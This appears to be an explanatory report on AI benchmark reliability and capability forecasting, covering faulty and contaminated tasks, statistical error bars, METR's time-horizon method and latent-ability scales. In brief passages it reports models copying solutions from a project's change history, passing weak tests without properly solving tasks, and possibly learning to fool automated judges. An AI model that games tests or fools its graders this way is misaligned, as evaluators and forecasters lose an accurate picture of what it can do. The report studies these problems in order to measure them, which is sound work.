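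In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, well above the apparent ceiling of 84%. That ceiling had seemed plausible when OpenAI published the audit in February, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Claude Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of those were solvable, perhaps by guessing what the tests required, or the model had memorized the solutions.

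This uncertainty makes it very hard to convert the score into ability. In a comment on the forum post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a reader used the benchmark to estimate time horizons. The increase from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% to 93.9% implied a jump from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The reader had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything". The change in the odds of solving a valid task also depends heavily on the ceiling. Between the two models, the odds rose by a factor of 3.7 if the ceiling is 100%, 15 if it is 95%, and about 150 if it is 94%.

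### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI's second objection to SWE-bench Verified was contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework that supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks.

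OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three reproduced the original solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check for such hints in the strongest cases. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score.

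How memorized answers affect a trend depends on whether newer models remember more of them. If a model could solve a share *p* of the tasks by itself and remembers the answers to a share *m* of the rest, it scores *p* + *m*(1 − *p*). Suppose *p* rises from 40% to 50% to 60% over three models while *m* rises from 0% to 10% to 20%. The scores are 40%, 55% and 68%, so progress appears to average 14 points per model instead of 10.

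Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization contributed to its SWE-bench results. An automated auditor compared each model's solutions with the original ones and estimated the probability that the model had memorized them. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any model. At a strict setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on each of three versions of SWE-bench. The original lead was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-Bench Pro, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Anthropic acknowledges signs that the newer model had memorized some of the harder tasks, and the auditor may have missed memorized solutions that the model rewrote.

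*How good is Mythos?* estimates that the model was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with a month or two on many other benchmarks. If memorization explains that whole difference, it would shift a forecast by only one or two months.

Having the answers in the training data doesn't always help a model much. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts, in its training data, but Claude Mythos Preview did better on 100 rewritten questions than on the originals. The evidence of memorization was stronger on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. The model answered 24% of the questions correctly without tools, though it worked out some of those answers by reasoning.

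### Errors in other benchmarks

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

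The best score was higher than 70% partly because some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, counted only unsolvable tasks and put their share at 15% to 24%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied the correct solution from the project's saved history of changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had therefore dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June. After the switch to another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later history and blocks internet access, but it still labels the benchmark "Flawed".

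Errors are also common in mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an early estimate that 7% of FrontierMath's problems had errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

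Simpler questions also contain errors, though fewer. Stanford AI Lab researchers cite an error rate of up to 5% for GSM8K. They developed a method that flags questions with unusual patterns in which models answer them correctly, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed.

Careful review doesn't catch every problem. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a newer version of the command-line test, received an average of three hours of human review each. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how thoroughly the tests checked each solution, and it rated 15 tasks low.

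| Benchmark | Who checked | Estimated share of faulty questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Brand and Denain | 5–10% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | about 30% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* | 15–24% (unsolvable tasks only) |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, early estimate | 7% |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, 2026 | 42% |
| GSM8K | Stanford AI Lab | up to 5% |

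Later audits of both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath found more errors than previously estimated. A forecaster who relies on a benchmark's first error estimate will therefore tend to set the ceiling on scores too high. But subtracting every faulty task would have set the ceiling too low on SWE-bench Verified, where a model scored ten points above the one OpenAI's audit implied.

### How common saturation is

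Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its scores can no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone can expect. They studied 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they took the gap between the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth-best, *s*<sub>5</sub>, and divided it by the gap's standard error (SE), which measures how much the gap would vary by chance:

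$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index *S* is close to 1 if chance could easily explain the gap, and close to 0 if it couldn't. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an *S* of at least 0.7, which the team counts as high saturation.

That number depends heavily on how the team calculated the standard error. Because tests range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, the team treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%. With √500, or about 22 questions, *S* is 0.77 and the test counts as highly saturated. With all 500, *S* is 0.003 and the test is among the least saturated. When the team used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although their order changed little. The ranking of benchmarks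 is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it is high even when the top models are all stuck at 30%. Forecasters need to distinguish this case from one where the top models score 95%, because a new kind of model could still improve a lot on 30%.

Saturation was more common on older benchmarks (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those up to two years old), but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private test sets. A forecaster can switch to a harder benchmark when an old one saturates, but then has to link its scores to the old ones.

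### What a score stands for

Even a benchmark with perfect questions may test something narrower than its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot measure traits such as personality directly.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. About 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues point out that exams such as AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators,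 use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

SWE-bench Verified is narrow too. Brand and Denain note that experienced engineers could do about 90% of its tasks in under an hour, and that half of the problems date from 2020 or earlier. They consider a near-perfect score strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects. But the benchmark doesn't cover other parts of a software engineer's job, such as designing systems and working from vague requests.

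One way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare its results with those of other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two requirements: tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give different results (discriminant validity). Both are hard to check for AI models because newer models tend to be better at everything.

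In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used two methods to check whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure something distinct from general test-taking. Zhu analyzed scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, for 96 configurations of AI models, each a model with a particular reasoning setting.

The first method was factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu removed the part of each score that could be predicted from release date, then looked for a separate economic factor. Using a rule set in advance, Zhu kept only factors that explained more than random data would. Only one general factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks don't measure a distinct ability.

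The second method was to hide one benchmark at a time and predict its scores from the other 11. If the economic benchmarks measure only general ability, no other predictor should do better than an average of the other scores. That average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but it also appeared on most of the other benchmarks, so it isn't specific to economic work.

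The two answers differ partly because the first method is stricter, and 96 configurations is a small number for it. The second result also depends on the prediction method. Linear methods, which fit the data best, favored the three factors, but decision-tree methods favored the average.

A forecaster who predicts a single index of general ability will probably predict all but a small part of an economic score. Zhu also found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor, so two benchmarks can look closely related mainly because scores on both rise over time. Both methods compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so neither can show whether a high score predicts useful work.

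### From test scores to useful work

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models and some of the original human solutions, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, even though the projects had used them. METR therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%.

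After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than their benchmark scores. Some changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others were badly written. METR doesn't treat this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, since the models had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompts might have helped.

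The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). So there is good evidence that the benchmark overstates how much useful work models can do, but only weak evidence that it overstates how fast they are improving. The gap between the benchmark score and the acceptance rate may be larger on harder tasks. In an earlier study, METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the 15 solutions that staff reviewed was ready to use.

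Even code that is ready to use may not save anyone time. METR's best-known study of this used AI tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers had chosen from their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. A forecaster could have predicted those scores perfectly and still been wrong about whether the tools would speed these developers up.

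METR (2026) reports in an update on a second trial that the result had probably reversed by late 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed work on which AI helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording their time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data and got speedups from 5% to 25%, depending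 on how it weighted tasks and developers.

Surveys are cheaper, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex questions about how much AI has helped them. Forecasters therefore have no reliable series of past productivity gains to extrapolate, and many use benchmark scores instead or predict something else, such as revenue.

### Can a flawed benchmark still be useful?

A flawed benchmark can still support good forecasts if its flaws stay the same. Forecasts of the score itself don't require the score to measure real ability, as long as the flaws benefit past and future models equally. Comparisons between models can also change little after large corrections to a benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that fixing FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. METR still recommends benchmarks as one source of evidence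 among several.

However, correcting a benchmark's faults can change how models rank. According to Stanford Report (2025), DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place among the models compared after researchers corrected one benchmark. Faults that stay the same can also affect scores by different amounts. In the example with a 90% ceiling, the bad questions are the same for every model, but they lower the first model's score by only one point and the last models' scores by almost ten.

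A measured trend can also change even when the ranking of models stays nearly the same. Zhu cites an index that combines benchmark scores with prices. Removing the benchmarks with suspected contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Someone choosing between models could have ignored the contamination, but in a three-year extrapolation the difference would compound to a factor of more than four.

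## How large is the random error in capability measurements, and does it matter?

Even a benchmark with perfect tasks has a limited number of them, so part of every score is luck. Suppose a model would solve a share *p* of all the tasks that the benchmark could have included. If an evaluator tests it on *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of such tests, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. If a model scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. If a model solves half of 12 tasks, the margin is 28 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

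The formula doesn't work for small tests with scores near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves all 12 tasks on a test, but a model that solves 78% of such tasks on average would still get all 12 right about one time in 20.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) noted that developers rarely published margins of error for question-and-answer tests. He adapted standard methods from other sciences and recommended reporting the standard error with every score.

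### Related questions, repeated runs and judges

The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about the same text. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 points to 1.34, which made the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

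Scores also vary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If an evaluator runs each question *K* times, then

$$SE^2 = \frac{V_{\text{questions}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}$$

*V*<sub>questions</sub> measures how much the model's success rate varies between questions, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> measures how much its results vary between runs of the same question. In an example of Miller's, the success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes *V*<sub>questions</sub> 1/12 and *V*<sub>runs</sub> 1/6. On 500 such questions, the margin of error is 4.4 points with one run per question and 2.9 with six. It would still be 2.5 points with unlimited runs, because rerunning a question doesn't add new ones.

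A forecaster who only wants to predict scores on the same 500 questions can ignore the first term, which leaves a margin of 1.5 points after six runs. The full margin of 2.9 points applies to anyone who treats the score as a measure of a broader ability.

Liu and Han reran the same models in the same scaffolds on 45 hard programming tasks, and in the median case 13% of the results changed. Two runs of a task disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single run, so *V*<sub>runs</sub> was about 0.065. Variation between runs alone would give a score from one run of each task a margin of about seven points.

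Some evaluators try to remove the variation by making the model always pick its most probable answer. Miller advises against this because it changes what the evaluator is measuring. If a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. This increases the differences in score between questions and can shift the average.

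Judges make mistakes too, and adding tasks doesn't help with those. If an automatic test accepts a share *f* of wrong solutions and rejects a share *r* of right ones, the expected score is

$$f + (1 - f - r)\,p$$

If a judge passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, a model series that really improves from 20% to 90% appears to improve from 27% to 86.5%. The measured gain in percentage points is 15% smaller than the real gain, whether the benchmark has 50 tasks or 5,000. If newer models get better at fooling the judge, it passes a larger share of wrong answers, and progress can look too fast instead.

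Forecasters often care more about the difference between two models than about either score. If both models answer the same questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Small tests are still very noisy, though. On a 198-question test like Miller's example, the smallest difference an evaluator would detect 80% of the time is about 13 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

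### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon also depends on a second set of measurements, how long people take to do each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A program scores their solutions the same way it scores the models'.

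About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. When nobody attempted a task or too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have such estimates.

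METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon. The constant β sets how fast success declines on longer tasks. It also determines the 80% time horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

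For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. On this curve, the model's success rate falls from 82% on one-hour tasks to 66% on four-hour tasks, 50% at 12 hours and 37% at 30 hours. Because the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If the model really solved 60% of 12-hour tasks and β were the same, its 50% horizon would be about 24 hours.

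METR finds the margin of error by resampling. Its tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. A program draws families at random, then tasks from those families, then runs of those tasks, allowing repeats at each step. It refits the curve to this sample to get a new horizon, and repeats the procedure many times. The margin of error is the range that contains the middle 95% of these horizons.

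Running each task several times narrows this interval less than one might expect. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result for 83% of the model-task pairs in METR's data, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent and the curve were right. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from which tasks are in the suite.

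### From seven months to 3.6

The first version of METR's time-horizon measurements, released in March 2025, used 170 tasks and showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because a description was confusing or models could score well without doing the task properly. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

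The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times with the new suite. METR also moved its tests to different software, which made little difference to most horizons.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A term in the calculation had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR's task suite was too easy to measure the strongest models reliably.

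Kinniment and colleagues introduced harder tasks in November 2026. On the tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a horizon of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

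The last column of this table shows how long four more doublings would take at each rate.

| Version | Models included | Doubling time (95% interval) | Four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, with later models added | since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 26 months |
| First version | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 22 months |
| First version | since 2024 | 109 days | 14 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with old estimates for the earliest models | since 2019 | 196 days | 26 months |
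| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 17 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 12 months |
| November 2026 | – | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 14 months |

The doubling time has roughly halved since METR's first report, but the new tasks explain only part of this. Within Time Horizon 1.1, leaving out models from before 2024 is enough to reduce the doubling time from 196 days to 89. The November estimate lies between the estimate for models since 2023 and the one for models since 2024, so it doesn't show that progress sped up again during 2026.

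### Claude Opus 4.6: between 5.3 and 66 hours

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The upper limit is more than twice as long as any task in METR's suite.

One cause was the small number of long tasks. If a model solves half of 31 tasks, its success rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. On Claude Opus 4.6's shallow curve, an error that large changes the horizon by more than a factor of three. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks, so most of the times are guesses.

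Claude Opus 4.6 also failed too rarely for evaluators to estimate precisely the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That estimate requires tasks well beyond that length, where the model mostly fails. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and the suite had none longer than 30 hours.

With so few failures on long tasks, easy tasks strongly affected the estimate. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail at very short tasks, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point toward longer tasks. As a test, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results.

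METR tried several other changes to the analysis. The last column shows how much later a forecast based only on this model would put any target, at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon | Delay in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours | – |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours | 1.5 months |
| The same β for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 1.9 months |
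| Correction for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.3 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 2.7 months |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.2 months |

Using the same β for every model deserves some weight, because it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's other methods. The drop on private tasks comes mainly from a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of these every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved it every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. These scores show how much a few tasks can change the result.

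The correction for human times addresses errors in METR's estimates of task length. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contained increased the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

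All the alternatives in the table lower the estimate, and only the last brings it close to the bottom of the interval. Eight or nine hours is probably a better single estimate than 12.

### What the noise costs a forecast

Each factor of two of error in the starting level shifts a forecast date by one doubling time. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours instead of 12, a forecast that started from this model alone would be 4.2 months too early at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If it was 66 hours, the forecast would be 8.9 months too late. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours thus shifts the forecast date by about 13 months, or by more than two years at the older doubling time of seven months.

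But most forecasters fit a line through many models, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. For example, 11 models might be released three months apart, with horizons that really double every 3.6 months. If the last measurement is too low by a factor of two and the others are accurate, the fitted line reaches a target four doublings away about two months too late, compared with 3.6 months for a forecast that uses only the last model. If the error in the last measurement were as large as the Claude Opus 4.6 interval allows, the fitted line would be at most 2.1 months too early or 5.5 months too late.

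Random error affects the doubling time even less. If all 11 measurements had independent errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, the fitted doubling time would usually be between 3.2 and 4.1 months. METR (2026) similarly notes that the slope of the trend is much the same whether the horizon of GPT-2, one of the oldest models it measured, was half a second or three seconds.

Real errors aren't independent across models, because METR gives every model the same tasks. An error that affects only the long tasks changes the slope of the trend, since only recent models can solve them. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that the human times for most long tasks are guesses, so a consistent bias in those guesses would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For instance, if the guesses doubled the newest models' horizons but horizons from two years earlier were correct,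 the true doubling time would be 4.2 months when the measured one was 3.6.

When METR changed its set of tasks, moving from its first suite to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which brings a target four doublings away about four and a half months closer. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a completely new suite could have changed the trend more. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

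The choice of years used to fit the trend can matter even more. Starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2024 lengthens the time needed for four doublings from 12 months to 26. This 14-month difference is larger than the full effect of the Claude Opus 4.6 interval at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Better measurements of old models won't show which years best predict future progress.

Human times are another source of disagreement about the level of models' horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. At the recent pace, this would move a forecast by only 1.3 to 2 months, in the opposite direction from most of METR's own corrections. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

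### Is each doubling the same size?

METR's curve assumes that doubling a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount, whether the task takes two minutes or ten hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve. They fitted it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, then checked how well it predicted results for task families they had left out. Their two versions of the curve had better average scores than a standard straight-line method on all 12 measures.

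Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same estimates.

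Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated a separate ability score for each model, without converting it into hours, and the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative progress even where its labels in hours are wrong.

Extending the trend to longer tasks is riskier. If tasks that take people between a week and a month are about equally hard for models, horizons could jump with little improvement in ability. Horizons could also stall while models keep improving, if those tasks get harder much faster than their length suggests. We can't tell which is more likely from the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, because they stop at 30 hours. According to Newsroom America, the tasks METR added in November 2026 would take people far longer, but Nguyen and Fithian's analysis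 came out earlier.

### Limits that smaller error bars would not remove

One of the main creators of METR's time horizon wrote a list of its limitations, which METR published. He warns readers not to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best, because the confidence intervals have usually extended a factor of two in each direction. He also wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

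A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at only about 50% of eight-hour tasks. That rate is far too low for much real work, so people can't hand over every task shorter than eight hours. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and faulty tasks would have to make up well under 1% of them. Even then, the margin of error on the success rate would be about one percentage point, as large as the failure rate.

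METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to score, unlike the work in many jobs. Developers train models on similar tasks, so scores on these tests probably overstate how useful the models are. METR also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work. None of its tasks involves working with another person over several exchanges, and nobody has defined what a three-year time horizon would mean for a project that depends on a manager's feedback.

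The author still stands by the long-run slope, which he considers more important than any one model's horizon. The original paper extrapolated that slope to predict a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or around the middle of 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

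Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He found that the 80% time horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as those Google had reported for its own. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace, and is larger than the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

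Naam's comparison tests METR's measurements only indirectly, because he estimated METR horizons for these models from an index that combines many benchmarks, and the companies measured different kinds of work in different ways. Gaps this large between domains are also consistent with METR's own results. If the gap were constant, forecasters could correct for it by moving their dates back. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months of data from one company can't establish a different doubling time, but a real difference in growth rate would affect long-range forecasts more than all the random error in METR's scores.

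## Do statistical models of past scores predict later scores?

METR's time horizon gives forecasters a single series to extend, but it covers only software tasks. In other areas, a benchmark often saturates within two years, and its replacement starts a new series at a low score. To get a continuous series, statisticians treat scores on many benchmarks as measures of one underlying, or latent, ability. A forecaster can extend the trend in latent ability and then convert it back into a benchmark score. This method doesn't explain why models improve, so its past accuracy gives some idea of how accurate a forecast can be when it relies on measurement without theory.

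### Three ways to turn many scores into one number

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model:

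$$S_m = w_1 B_{1,m} + w_2 B_{2,m} + \dots + w_8 B_{8,m}, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_8^2 = 1$$

*B*<sub>i,m</sub> is the score of model *m* on benchmark *i*. The condition on the weights prevents larger weights from inflating the sum. If all eight scores rose and fell together in fixed proportions, this one number would capture all the variation between models. In the real data, it captured nearly 80%. Adding a second number, which emphasizes math and code, and a third, which mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%.

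Elo ratings come from people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena instead of from test scores. The difference between two models' ratings, *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, predicts how a vote between their answers will go:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model with an Elo lead of 100 points wins 64% of the votes, and one with a lead of 200 wins 76%. Elo ratings have no ceiling, whereas a principal component stops rising once models saturate all the benchmarks in it. But a rating only compares a model with the others on the site, and that group keeps changing. In the data of Pimpale and colleagues, the first principal component and the Elo rating were closely but not perfectly related (R² = 0.74).

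Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a scale that could span many years. A plain average of each model's scores wouldn't do, because newer models take harder tests and their average could fall while they improve. Instead, they estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

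*C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α<sub>b</sub> is high if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because scores then rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability. A computer program looks for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

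The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4, and with difficulties of 2 and 3. The first three capabilities are estimates by Ho and colleagues, and the last adds one year of progress at 0.55 units a year, the rate they found for the best models.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
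| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 59% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
| One year after GPT-5 | 3.20 | 99% | 69% |

The last two steps in capability are almost the same size. On the easier benchmark, the first step adds 34 points and the second adds 6. On the harder one, they add 17 and 49. Although the models improved steadily, someone who followed only the easier benchmark would report a slowdown, and someone who followed only the harder one would report a sudden acceleration.

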